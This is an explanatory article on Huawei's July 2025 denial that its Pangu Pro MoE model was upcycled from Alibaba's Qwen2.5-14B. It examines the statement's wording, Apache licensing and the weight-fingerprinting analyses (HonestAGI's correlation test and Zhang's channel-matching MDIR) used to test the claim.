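# Huawei's July 2025 statement denying that its Pangu model copied Alibaba's Qwen

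## The model, the laboratory and the accusation

On Saturday 5 July 2025, Noah's Ark Lab, the AI research laboratory of the Chinese technology company Huawei, published a short statement on WeChat denying that it had built one of its language models, Pangu Pro MoE, from a competitor's. Huawei had released the model's files five days earlier for anyone to download. An unidentified group called HonestAGI had compared them with those of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that Alibaba released in 2024, and concluded that Huawei's model was derived from Alibaba's. The laboratory replied that it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend, Huawei's own line of AI chips, and had not made it by further training another company's model. It said that some basic code drew on open-source projects under their licences. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025)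 described a public rebuttal as an unusual step for a "secretive" lab.

### The laboratory and the chips

Noah's Ark Lab dates from 2012. In May of that year, *Job Opportunities at New Research Lab in Hong Kong* (2012) advertised posts at an AI and data mining laboratory that Huawei was about to open, with research areas ranging from recommendation systems to natural language processing. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) credits the machine-learning researcher Qiang Yang with setting it up. By 2015 the lab also had a site in Shenzhen, according to CUHK's talk announcement, *Recent Advances in Research at Noah's Ark Lab* (2015). The lab is part of a larger Huawei research arm named after the disaster film *2012*, in which people build arks to survive a global catastrophe. The Shanghai news site SHINE says the lab's own name also comes from the film.

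Huawei launched the Pangu series in 2021, early by Chinese standards. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, it then came to look like a laggard. Most of its users were in government, finance and manufacturing, while Alibaba's Qwen reached consumers through chatbots. Huawei gave away Pangu Pro MoE to try to win over developers.

Pangu also served as an advertisement for Huawei's Ascend chips. US export controls cut Huawei off from Nvidia's high-end processors and from the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* recounts that this pushed the company to build its own supply chain. A buyer weighing Ascend against Nvidia wants to know whether anyone can train a competitive large model on it, which is a much harder test than running a finished one. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI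 model plagiarism claims* cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that the newer Ascend 910C was less than a year behind the H20, the processor Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China, while the older 910B had been two years behind. A strong model trained on Ascend would support that kind of estimate, but much less so if the model had done much of its learning before it reached an Ascend chip.

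HonestAGI's paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company under chip restrictions, in a hurry to show off its hardware, might start from somebody else's model to save time. That is a possible motive, but the same pressure gave Huawei an equally good reason to carry out the full training run, so it does little to settle what happened. Huawei's later models do little to settle it either. In 2026 the company released openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion parameters, about seven times as many as Pangu Pro MoE. *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights and Code* (Open Source For You, 2026) relays Huawei's account that the whole pretraining run took place on Ascend 910B chips. That account bears on what Ascend chips can do, but not on where the 2025 model's weights came from.

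### Weights, code and upcycling

A released language model consists of code and weights. The code, typically a few thousand lines, specifies which calculations to perform and in what order. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers used in those calculations, and they hold everything the model has learned. Two companies can run identical code and have entirely different models, because training gave them different weights. HonestAGI's main charge concerned the weights, and reusing openly licensed code, which is ordinary practice, is weak evidence about them.

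According to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on the Chinese platform GitCode, along with basic inference code, which runs a finished model. Outsiders could therefore inspect the weights, but the inference code does not show how they were produced.

Training a model means feeding it text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjusting its weights after each batch so that it predicts the next token a little better. Training from scratch starts with random weights, while incremental training, or continued training, starts with the weights of an existing model. Because the procedure is otherwise the same, the dispute centered on whether the starting weights leave traces that remain after training on trillions more tokens.

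The difference in size does not by itself rule out that Pangu Pro MoE, with 72 billion parameters, descends from Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion. The two models also differ in design. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all of its weights. Each layer has an attention block, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model like Pangu replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones in parallel, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model hold far more parameters without a matching rise in the computation needed for each token.

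But a developer can turn a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model by upcycling it. The developer keeps the attention weights, fills the experts with copies or pieces of the feed-forward weights, adds a new router, and trains the enlarged model further. Upcycling is incremental training that starts with a change of architecture. Yoon and colleagues note that Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B this way from its own dense Qwen-1.8B. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei upcycled a Qwen model to make Pangu, and the fivefold difference in size between the two does not rule that out.

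### How Pangu Pro MoE works

Huawei had described the model in a technical report in May 2025, a month before the release. The report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025), gives a total of 71.99 billion parameters, of which 16.5 billion are active for any one token. The model has 48 layers, each with four shared experts that process every token and 64 other experts, eight of which process any given token. The experts hold about 95% of the parameters and the attention blocks about 5%.

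The design addresses uneven workloads across chips. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the experts over several. An ordinary router picks the eight highest-scoring experts regardless of which chips they are on. If four of them share a chip, the other chips have to wait for it to finish. The Pangu Team measures the problem with an imbalance score, which is the number of expert computations on the busiest chip minus the number on the least busy, divided by the number of tokens in the batch. In a simulation with 64 experts on eight chips, eight random picks per token and 16 tokens per batch, some imbalance was almost certain.

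Huawei's answer is the mixture of grouped experts, or MoGE:

1. Divide the 64 experts into eight groups of eight, and typically give each group its own chip.
2. For each token, let the router score all 64 experts, and convert the scores into positive shares that sum to one.
3. Within each group, keep the expert with the highest share and set the other seven to zero.
4. Run the token through the eight survivors, weight their outputs by their shares, and add the output of the shared experts.

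Every group now does one expert's work for each token, so the imbalance score is zero by construction. The router loses some freedom, since it can no longer choose two strong experts from the same group. Some experts within a group can still be chosen more often than others, so the team adds a penalty during training to spread the tokens more evenly there. The gain in practice was large, but smaller than the perfect score suggests. The team reports that MoGE cut the load imbalance between chips by more than half, measured by the widest gap in running time for two of the operations involved.

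The team also fitted the model's other dimensions to the hardware. It simulated candidate designs of 60 to 80 billion parameters, with between 40 and 64 layers and various widths, and picked the one with the best predicted speed on two Ascend products. Huawei therefore has an account of where the shape of its model came from, but the shape does not determine the starting weights. A developer could fill grouped experts with random numbers or with pieces of an existing dense model, and MoGE would route tokens through them the same way.

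The report describes a pretraining run of 13 trillion tokens on about 4,000 Ascend chips. The run had three phases: 9.6 trillion tokens of general text, 3 trillion weighted towards science, code and reasoning, and a final 0.4 trillion of especially high-quality material. The team then trained the model on worked examples and with reinforcement learning. In the team's own tests, the model beat several open models of around 30 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

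A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which puts the training at roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The report rates each chip at 256 trillion operations a second, so 4,000 of them would need about two weeks at full speed. Real training runs reach only a fraction of full speed, so one to two months is a fairer guess. That is expensive, but well within the means of a company that makes the chips. The figures are plausible, but they don't show that the model was trained from scratch, because a developer could train an upcycled model on the same 13 trillion tokens.

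### From the release to the statement

Huawei released the model on Monday 30 June 2025. News outlets differ by a day or so about what came next, but arXiv's submission record shows that Yoon and colleagues submitted their paper to the preprint server on Wednesday 2 July, at 12:29 UTC. Their accompanying comment flagged "a potential case of model plagiarism, copyright violation, and information fabrication" in Huawei's technical report. The analysis was therefore finished within about two days of the release. The method involves no training, only downloading weights and computing simple statistics on them, which makes that speed less suspicious.

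However, arXiv checks new papers before posting them, so a paper's submission date is not its publication date. The public controversy began on GitHub, the code-sharing site. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), from the business site TMTPost, dates the GitHub version to Friday 4 July, as does Reuters, which places it one day before the laboratory's Saturday statement. Tech Edition (2025) dates HonestAGI's claim to 5 July, which would be three days after the paper reached arXiv. TMTPost dates the laboratory's statement to 5 July, as does *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025), from the Chinese financial news service Yicai. *Huawei Denies Model AI Pangu Plagiarizing Alibaba's Qwen*, from the Indonesian outlet VOI, gives Sunday 6 July instead. That looks like a mistake, since it keeps the one-day gap that Reuters reported but moves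 both events. The most plausible timeline is a release on 30 June, a finished paper on 2 July, the GitHub version on 4 July and the denial on 5 July.

The paper concluded that Pangu Pro MoE was upcycled from Qwen2.5-14B rather than trained from scratch. It based this conclusion on a 0.927 correlation between patterns in the two models' weights.

### Who HonestAGI is

Nobody has publicly established who wrote the paper. It carries six names: Do-hyeon Yoon, Minsoo Chun, Thomas Allen, Hans Müller, Min Wang and Rajesh Sharma. It lists no university or company, only an "Honest AGI Community" and an Outlook email address, and it declares no outside funding or competing interests. zhangxinyue reports that the author on GitHub claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Reuters could not reach the group or find out who was behind it. The names may be real or invented, and the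 authors may be outsiders, competitors or people with some connection to Huawei; no public evidence makes any of these more likely than the others.

The paper gives some reason for wariness. Critics complained that it cites studies that do not exist, as the Ukrainian site dev.ua reported, and the reference list at least partly supports them. Three entries, supposedly preprints from October 2022, May 2023 and June 2023, have serial numbers ending in 01234, 01236 and 01235, a pattern that is unlikely in genuine papers from three different months. The paper also gives the size of Huawei's training run as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Whoever wrote it worked fast, did not check everything, and may well have used a language model to draft parts of it. The central claim can still be checked independently, because Huawei and Alibaba had both published their models'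 weights and anyone with enough disk space could repeat the comparison.

The GitHub repository had been taken down by Monday 7 July, according to zhangxinyue, and a day later Trivium China's *Is Huawei's Pangu model a Qwen knockoff?* (2025) described the whole account as deleted. A copy survived on the Wayback Machine, the web archive. Another GitHub user, sweetsky123 (2025), re-uploaded the material as *LLM-Fingerprint*, writing that the original had "inexplicably disappeared". HonestAGI may have removed it, or GitHub may have acted on a complaint; sweetsky123 offers no evidence either way. The re-upload has been read-only since 31 July 2025. It contains the paper and material HonestAGI added later, including measurements made in answer to readers and messages from people who claimed to work on Huawei's team.

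## What the statement said and what it left open

The laboratory's WeChat post ran to a few paragraphs, much shorter than the paper it answered, and included no measurements or training records. It did not name Alibaba, Qwen or HonestAGI. It referred only to other manufacturers and other open-source models, and Reuters noted that it did not elaborate on which ones the laboratory had borrowed from. The post opened by describing the controversy as a discussion of Pangu's open-source code, which is odd because the paper was mainly about weights. At least one outlet, ICT Business, understood the accusation the same way. Its article *Huawei Dismissed Accusations of Copying Rival AI Models* summarised it as a charge that Pangu used rivals' source code without credit.

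The post contains seven claims. The table lists what would make each one false and whether it could still be true if Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B's weights.

| Claim | What would make it false | Could it be true of a model built from Qwen's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei developed and trained the model on Ascend | Huawei ran a substantial part of the training on other chips | Yes |
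| Huawei did not incrementally train another manufacturer's model | Training began from such a model's weights | No |
| The architecture contains key innovations | Someone else had already published the same design | Yes |
| The model is a first for Ascend | A comparable Ascend model came earlier | Yes |
| Some basic components draw on other open models' code | Huawei wrote all of the code independently | Yes |
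| Huawei followed the licences and kept copyright notices | A file of borrowed code lacks its notice | Yes, for the code |
| Huawei respects third-party intellectual property | Huawei infringed somebody's rights | Only if Huawei met the terms of Qwen's licence |

The reply to HonestAGI therefore depends on one clause. Nearly everything else in the post could be accurate even if Pangu were an enlarged Qwen.

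### Training on Ascend, and being first

The claim about Ascend has the most evidence, though all of it comes from Huawei. The technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE*, describes the cluster and the phases of training in some detail. Outsiders can't confirm the hardware from the released files, because the weights don't show which chips were used to train them.

Even if Huawei's claim about Ascend training and a new architecture is true, the model could still have inherited weights from another model. In 2023, Huawei researchers built the 1.085-trillion-parameter PanGu-Σ by expanding their earlier dense model, PanGu-α, with a new expert architecture and training the result for about 100 days on 512 Ascend chips. Reusing those weights was unobjectionable because they were Huawei's own, but the same method would work with another company's weights.

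The Ascend claim would be much less impressive if Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, because more than half of the computation behind Pangu Pro MoE would then have happened on Alibaba's machines. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the 14-billion-parameter model would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ for Huawei's run. Huawei could still truthfully say that the model was trained on Ascend, but not that it was trained entirely on Ascend.

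The translation of the "first" claim therefore matters. According to Reuters, the laboratory called Pangu Pro MoE the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips. Bloomberg Law has it as the world's first model "of its kind" to be trained on them. The Chinese wording is narrower than either and translates roughly as the world's first mixture-of-experts model of its specification designed for the Ascend platform. Bloomberg Law's version is closer because it keeps a qualifier that Reuters dropped, although it changes "designed for" to "trained on". The word "entirely" in the Reuters version makes the sentence look like a second denial of the accusation. The Chinese claim is about which platform the model was designed for, and it would still hold even if the starting weights came from Alibaba.

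The Reuters version would also have been false, given Huawei's earlier models. Huawei trained PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters, on Ascend chips in 2021, and PanGu-Σ followed two years later. Only weeks before the Pangu Pro MoE report, the same team published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes how to train a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on Ascend. The laboratory is very unlikely to have forgotten these models, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

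The narrow claim is safer but less informative. The statement does not define which models count as "of its specification". If the phrase means about 72 billion parameters in total with 16 billion active, there may have been no other such models, so being first would mean little. The "designed for" part has decent support, since Huawei simulated many candidate designs on Ascend hardware before choosing one.

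### The new architecture

The laboratory said it had made "key innovations" in architecture and technical features, and gave one example, MoGE's grouped routing. Efficient Ops, in *Are Huawei’s Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba’s Qwen‑2.5 14B Model Really Identical?*, paraphrased this as a claim to have a novel architecture that addresses load balancing in large-scale distributed training. The technical report supports the claim with a full description of the router and tests of its speed, so this is one of the easier claims to examine.

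Huawei's router was partly new. In its V3 model of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already limited each token to experts in a few groups, also to make the work easier to spread across machines. Huawei's router goes further by taking the same number of experts from every group. This is a real difference, and companies commonly call such a difference a "key innovation".

None of this is very relevant to the accusation, because an upcycled model can also use MoGE. HonestAGI's main evidence came from the attention weights, which MoGE does not change.

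### The denial of incremental training

One brief clause in the statement directly addresses the accusation. BiaNews' *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially* (2025) translates it almost literally as saying that the model "is not based on incremental training of models from other vendors". Reuters uses almost the same words.

Two other outlets made the claim stronger. The Decoder reported that Huawei had trained the model from scratch, and zhangxinyue reported that Huawei had developed it from scratch. The Chinese clause rules out only other companies' models, so a Pangu that began from an earlier Pangu would satisfy it, as PanGu-Σ would have, but "from scratch" would be false. The phrase seems to have been too strong even within Huawei. 快科技's *华为多名AI人才离职创业！90后 "盘古少帅" 新公司估值达1亿美元* (2026) reports that Wang Yunhe, then the laboratory's director,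 acknowledged on the company's internal network that Pangu was not developed entirely from zero.

The distinction would matter most if an earlier Pangu had itself come from Qwen. Huawei could then truthfully say that it had started from its own model, while giving a false impression of that model's origins. A fair reader would take the clause to exclude this too, since a model two steps removed from Qwen is still based on Qwen. But the laboratory did not say what the starting weights were, though one more sentence would have settled the question.

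The term "incremental training" is also somewhat ambiguous. It usually covers upcycling, but a very literal defender could argue that a model with a new architecture is a new model, so training it is not incremental. The defender could also argue that the term does not cover copying only the attention weights and starting the experts from random numbers. Neither reading is natural, and it would be uncharitable to assume that the laboratory had one in mind. Still, HonestAGI specifically alleged upcycling, and the laboratory denied "incremental training" instead.

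On any reading, the denial leaves out some kinds of borrowing, such as distillation, in which a developer has an existing model write answers to millions of questions and trains a new model on that text. This passes on some of the older model's abilities without its weights. A Pangu model trained from random weights on text written by Qwen would be consistent with everything in the statement. HonestAGI did not allege distillation, which would not ordinarily make the two models' weights resemble each other, so the omission does not weaken Huawei's defence.

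The denial also covers only Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei released a dense Pangu model with 7 billion parameters on the same day, and BiaNews describes both as under suspicion. The laboratory did not say where the smaller model's weights came from.

The laboratory offered no evidence for this clause, though it would have had some if the denial was true. Training runs on thousands of chips break down often, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. An early checkpoint would look close to random if the run began with random weights, but would resemble Qwen if the model was upcycled from it, because trillions of tokens of further training would not yet have reduced the resemblance.

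The record of the model's errors during training would also help. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A model with random weights can do little better than guess among all the tokens in its vocabulary. With about 150,000 tokens, each has a probability of about 1/150,000 at the start, so the loss is close to ln(150,000), or 11.9. An upcycled model that kept its old vocabulary would normally start far lower. One with a new vocabulary might start about as high, but its loss should fall much faster, because most of its layers would already be trained to process language.

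A company could fake a loss curve or, with more effort, a checkpoint. Few companies publish either, so their absence isn't suspicious in itself, but a company publicly accused of copying has more reason than usual to publish them. ICT Business reported that the laboratory said it would welcome "in-depth and professional discussions on technical details" with the open-source community, which makes the lack of any details in the post more noticeable.

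### The borrowed code and the Qwen notice

The laboratory was more forthcoming about code. 羊城晚报's *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026) reproduces the passage in Chinese. The laboratory first said that the code for some basic components "referred to" common open-source practice, using the soft verb 参考, which means to consult or refer to. It then acknowledged more concretely that this involved some open-source code from other open-source large models. Zhang translates the passage in much the same way.

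So with this sentence the laboratory admitted that Huawei had reused code, not just read it. The laboratory did not identify the components or say how much of their code came from elsewhere. Because Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, the sentence could refer to one other model or to several.

Readers could identify one source without the laboratory's help, because Huawei's released files contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". HonestAGI's GitHub post cited the line as evidence, as zhangxinyue reported. It named the company whose model Huawei was accused of copying, and to someone who had just read about a 0.927 correlation, it looked like a label that the copyist had forgotten to remove.

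A more ordinary explanation for the copyright line is that the team edited a file from Transformers, a Hugging Face library that many developers use to run language models. The line matches the start of the standard notice on the library's Qwen2 code, and teams often edit an existing model's file to make their own model work with the library. Transformers uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who distributes modified source code to keep the copyright notices that apply to it, so deleting the line would have breached the licence. The laboratory was citing the same line as its critics when it said that it had clearly marked the copyright of open-source code in the files.

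Such a notice reveals little about a model's weights, as Qwen's own code shows. The Qwen2 file in Transformers has included a note that its code is based on two older models, GPT-NeoX from the research group EleutherAI and OPT from Meta. Nobody concludes from this that Alibaba trained Qwen from those models' weights.

The notice is at most weak evidence that Pangu's weights came from Qwen. A developer who upcycled Qwen would very probably start from Qwen's code as well, which would explain the notice, but such notices are also common when a developer trains a model independently. A developer trying to hide the origin of the weights would also have an obvious reason to delete the line. Borrowed code can explain why two models share design features, such as the order of operations in a layer, but not why the learned numbers in those layers would match.

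zhangxinyue mentions two earlier disputes, one over reused architecture and the other over copied weights. In 2023 critics noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the architecture of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. The company said it had trained the weights itself, and changed the names back. In 2024 a Stanford team's Llama3-V turned out to be a repackaged version of the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, including its weights. (zhangxinyue credits that model to Moonshot AI, but it came from the start-up ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.) The laboratory's admission makes Pangu's case at least comparable to Yi-34B's, except that Huawei kept the copyright notice. HonestAGI made the more serious allegation, that Huawei had copied weights.

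A single file of borrowed code without its notice would refute Huawei's claim that it followed the licences "strictly". The Qwen notice is evidence of compliance only in the files where it appears. The laboratory also said that it respects third-party intellectual property and favours inclusive, fair and sustainable open source, but these are statements of attitude that a reader cannot check.

### What Qwen's licence would have required

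Alibaba also released the weights of Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0. The licence lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute them without payment, including for commercial use, so Huawei would not have needed permission to upcycle the model. To distribute the result, it would have had to include a copy of the licence, mark modified files as changed, keep the relevant copyright and attribution notices, and pass on the attributions in any file named NOTICE.

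These duties are light, since Apache 2.0 does not require a developer to mention Qwen in the new model's name or advertising, or to release the new model on the same terms. The catalogue entry for *Pangu Pro MoE* lists Huawei's own Pangu Model License Agreement, and a developer may put terms like these on a derivative of an Apache-licensed work if it also meets the original conditions. Alibaba set stricter terms for some other Qwen models. Under the Qwen2.5-72B licence, developers who use that model to create or improve another model, and then distribute the new one, must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. If HonestAGI had named the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the source, undisclosed reuse would have been a clearer violation.

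If Huawei used the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model, the legal question is whether it passed on the licence and notices that belonged to them, which is narrower than whether it plagiarised. The Qwen line in the code files may not be enough, since a reader would take it to refer to the code. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects weights at all. An automated process produces them, and many legal systems protect only works with a human author. If weights have no copyright, copying them without credit may infringe nothing, though it could still lead to claims under contract or unfair-competition law.

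Whether Huawei infringed is therefore a separate question from whether it gave a true account of the model's origin. Huawei could have trained every weight itself and still infringed by leaving a notice off a borrowed file. If it instead upcycled Qwen with all the right notices, it infringed nothing, but its denial of incremental training would be untrue. Most of the post defends Huawei against the charge of infringement, where its position was fairly secure and a missing notice would be easy to add.

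Reuters reported that HonestAGI had also alleged that Huawei fabricated information in its technical reports and made false claims about its investment in training the model. These allegations concern what Huawei told the public about the model, so complying with Apache 2.0 would not refute them.

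## Testing the denial against the model's weights

If the laboratory's denial is true, Pangu Pro MoE's weights should be no more similar to Qwen2.5-14B's than to those of any other independently trained model. HonestAGI tested this by comparing coarse statistics of each layer. A month later, Ruichong Zhang tried to match the two models' internal channels one by one in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025). Zhang's result is much harder to reconcile with the denial than HonestAGI's.

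### HonestAGI's comparison

Each attention block contains four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix feeds the result back into the model. Yoon and colleagues reduce each matrix to a single number and compare how that number changes from layer to layer:

1. For each layer l, take the standard deviation of all the weights in the query matrix, σₗ = std(Qₗ). A model with L layers gives a sequence σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L.
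2. Normalise the sequence by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its own standard deviation s, so that zₗ = (σₗ − μ) / s. This removes differences in overall scale.
3. Correlate the sequences of models A and B, ρ = (1/L) × Σ zₗᴬzₗᴮ. The result runs from −1 to 1.
4. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices, and average the four correlations.

When two models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter sequence by linear interpolation. Both models here have 48 layers, so this step was unnecessary. The group preferred attention matrices because upcycling can change the feed-forward weights directly. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so shuffling the weights would not conceal copying in this test.

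The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so Pangu looked closer to Qwen2.5-14B than most Qwen models did to each other.

HonestAGI also checked the method on models with known parents. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had almost the same curves as Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the model Nvidia had fine-tuned to make it. Two community models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B also kept their parent's curves. The most relevant check was on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a dense model. Its attention curves remained similar to the original's. These checks suggest that the method can identify a derivative, but they don't show how often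 it would give a false match for an unrelated model. Fine-tuning also changes a model far less than 13 trillion tokens of further training would.

Finally, the group compared the feed-forward weights. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, had clearly different curves, while Pangu's and Qwen2.5-14B's were very similar. One control pair is a weak baseline, but this comparison may deserve more attention than it got. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhuoying Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward layers separate independently trained models better than attention layers do, though it used a different statistic, so the finding may not apply here.

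### The problem with comparing trends

A high correlation does not require any individual weights to match. Consider two unrelated models with four layers each, in which the standard deviation happens to rise steadily with depth:

| Layer | Model A, σ | Model A, normalised | Model B, σ | Model B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −1.34 | 0.030 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.012 | −0.45 | 0.035 | −0.45 |
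| 3 | 0.014 | 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 1.34 | 0.045 | 1.34 |

Model B's weights are about three times as spread out as model A's, and the two models need not have any weights in common. After normalisation, the two sequences are identical, so their correlation is exactly 1.

Real models have the same problem, although they have more layers and bumpier curves. HonestAGI had only 48 numbers per matrix, and because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, those numbers contain less information than 48 independent measurements would. Developers who use similar architectures and training settings may get similar trends without sharing any weights. Correlating the changes from each layer to the next, instead of the values themselves, would reduce the problem. In the four-layer example, every change within a model is the same, so there would be nothing left to correlate. Two models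 that shared the same irregular bumps would still score highly.

A reply on GitHub, reportedly from Pangu's developers, objected that unrelated models also correlate highly under this method. HonestAGI responded to readers with further measurements. The reply's authorship and figures are hard to confirm, but Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later ran their own implementation of HonestAGI's method on 27 pairs of models from different organisations. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above Pangu's 0.927. The highest score, 0.956, was between Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B.

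Those results are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. If they were correct, they would defeat HonestAGI's argument, since nearly a fifth of the unrelated pairs would look more suspicious than Pangu and Qwen. But Chen and colleagues also propose a score called Trace, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix and correlates the resulting sequences. When a matrix's weights average close to zero, as they usually do, this number is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant. Multiplying by a constant does not affect a correlation, so the two methods should agree almost exactly on the attention matrices.

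Trace also includes three feed-forward matrices, which can raise or lower the average. DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B score 0.928 by HonestAGI's method but only 0.170 by Trace. For both figures to be right, the three feed-forward correlations would have to average about −0.84, with the two models' feed-forward trends running in nearly opposite directions. That is possible, but it is more likely that one of the two implementations departs from its published formula. By Trace, the 27 unrelated pairs average 0.311 and none exceeds 0.622, which is close to the range HonestAGI reported. Compared with those scores, Pangu's 0.927 looks unusual again.

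Ordinary derivatives scored much higher than Pangu by both methods. Every pair with a common base model scored at least 0.997, but these models had only been fine-tuned, not trained on trillions of further tokens. Mixtral 8x7B, the one mixture-of-experts model in the study, is a closer comparison. It scored 0.986 with Mistral 7B by HonestAGI's method and 0.868 by Trace. A third method, which compares attention weights directly, gave this pair 0.67 and every other pair of differently sized siblings less than 0.09. Mixtral therefore probably inherited weights from Mistral 7B. Pangu's score is about what one might expect from a heavily retrained derivative, but there are too few known cases to say how likely such a score would be without copying.

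HonestAGI's method also did well on LeaFBench, a public benchmark that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2025, scoring 0.996 out of 1. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that the benchmark contains 149 variants of seven base models, produced by techniques such as fine-tuning, merging, distillation, retrieval and different system prompts. Retrieval gives a finished model outside documents, and a system prompt gives it instructions. Neither changes the weights, so a method that reads the weights will find an exact match. Zhang and Goldstein noted in 2026 that the benchmark leaves out some kinds of derivation. *Reading Between the Lines* does not name upcycling among the techniques, so the score is weak evidence that the method works in a case like Pangu's.

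### Matching the channels one by one

A better test would look for something that similar training settings cannot produce. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each position in that list is a channel. Both Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 channels. The channels have no natural order, because the random starting weights influence what each one represents. Two independently trained models may learn similar things about the word "take", but there is no reason for channel 17 of one to behave like any particular channel of the other.

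Zhang's method, Matrix-Driven Instant Review (MDIR), uses this fact. It starts with the embedding matrix, which holds one row of 5,120 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Call the two models' embedding matrices E and E′, restricted to tokens that appear in both vocabularies. MDIR first finds the rotation U that best carries one set of rows onto the other. It does this with a standard operation called polar decomposition, which extracts the rotation-like part of the product EᵀE′. (Strictly, U may include a reflection.)

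If the models are unrelated, U should look like a random rotation, in which each channel of one model corresponds weakly to all the channels of the other. If one model inherited the other's weights, U should match each channel of one model to a single channel of the other. MDIR therefore searches for the reordering of channels, P, that best fits U, and adds up the entries of U at the matched positions. This sum is the trace c = Tr(PUᵀ), which would be 5,120 for a perfect match.

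The remaining step is to work out how large c could be by chance. For a random rotation and one fixed reordering, the probability of a trace of at least c is roughly exp(−c²/2). But MDIR picks the best of all n! possible reorderings of n channels, so the probability has to be multiplied by that number:

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

For 5,120 channels, the factorial correction keeps the bound on the p-value above 1 until the trace c reaches about 278, so a lower trace is not evidence of a relationship. Above 278, the bound falls so fast that a trace only slightly higher meets Zhang's threshold for reporting a relationship, a p-value below 2 × 10⁻²³.

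Pangu's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, differs from Qwen's, and this could have been an obstacle to the test. HonestAGI had noticed the difference and guessed that Huawei gave random starting values to the tokens that did not match. Zhang counted 153,376 tokens in Pangu's vocabulary and 151,665 in Qwen's. The two share 101,486 tokens, which is about two-thirds of Pangu's vocabulary and far more than the method needs.

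The trace on those shared tokens was 3,862, about 14 times the level that chance could plausibly reach and 75% of a perfect match. Zhang reports a p-value of 10^−3,222,373. The attention matrices and the shared experts also gave extremely low p-values, so Huawei borrowing only Qwen's embeddings cannot explain the result. Zhang concludes that Pangu Pro MoE "reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B".

### How far to trust the result

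The p-value is not a literal probability, because it assumes exact arithmetic and perfectly random rotations, whereas developers train models with rounded numbers, and the calculation can be unstable. Zhang warns that in a bad case numerical error could halve the trace. A trace of 1,931 would still be about seven times the chance level and give a p-value of around 10⁻⁷⁹³'⁰⁰⁰. Only a basic mistake, such as comparing the wrong files, could produce an error large enough to make the result consistent with Huawei's denial.

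The controls make a basic flaw in the method less likely. MDIR found no significant relationship between Llama-3.1-8B and either of two Qwen models, although Llama and Qwen also have different tokenizers with many tokens in common. It also found none between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese mixture-of-experts models with similar designs. It found the expected relationships between successive versions of Llama and of Qwen, and between Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller models that Meta pruned from it.

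The reported p-values cannot be compared directly across pairs because they depend on the number of channels, but Zhang's formula can convert them back into traces. The trace for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 99.9% of the value for a perfect match. For Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhang describes as a case of heavy continued training, it is about 71%. By this measure Pangu, at 75%, is about as close to Qwen2.5-14B as Qwen2.5-7B is to its predecessor.

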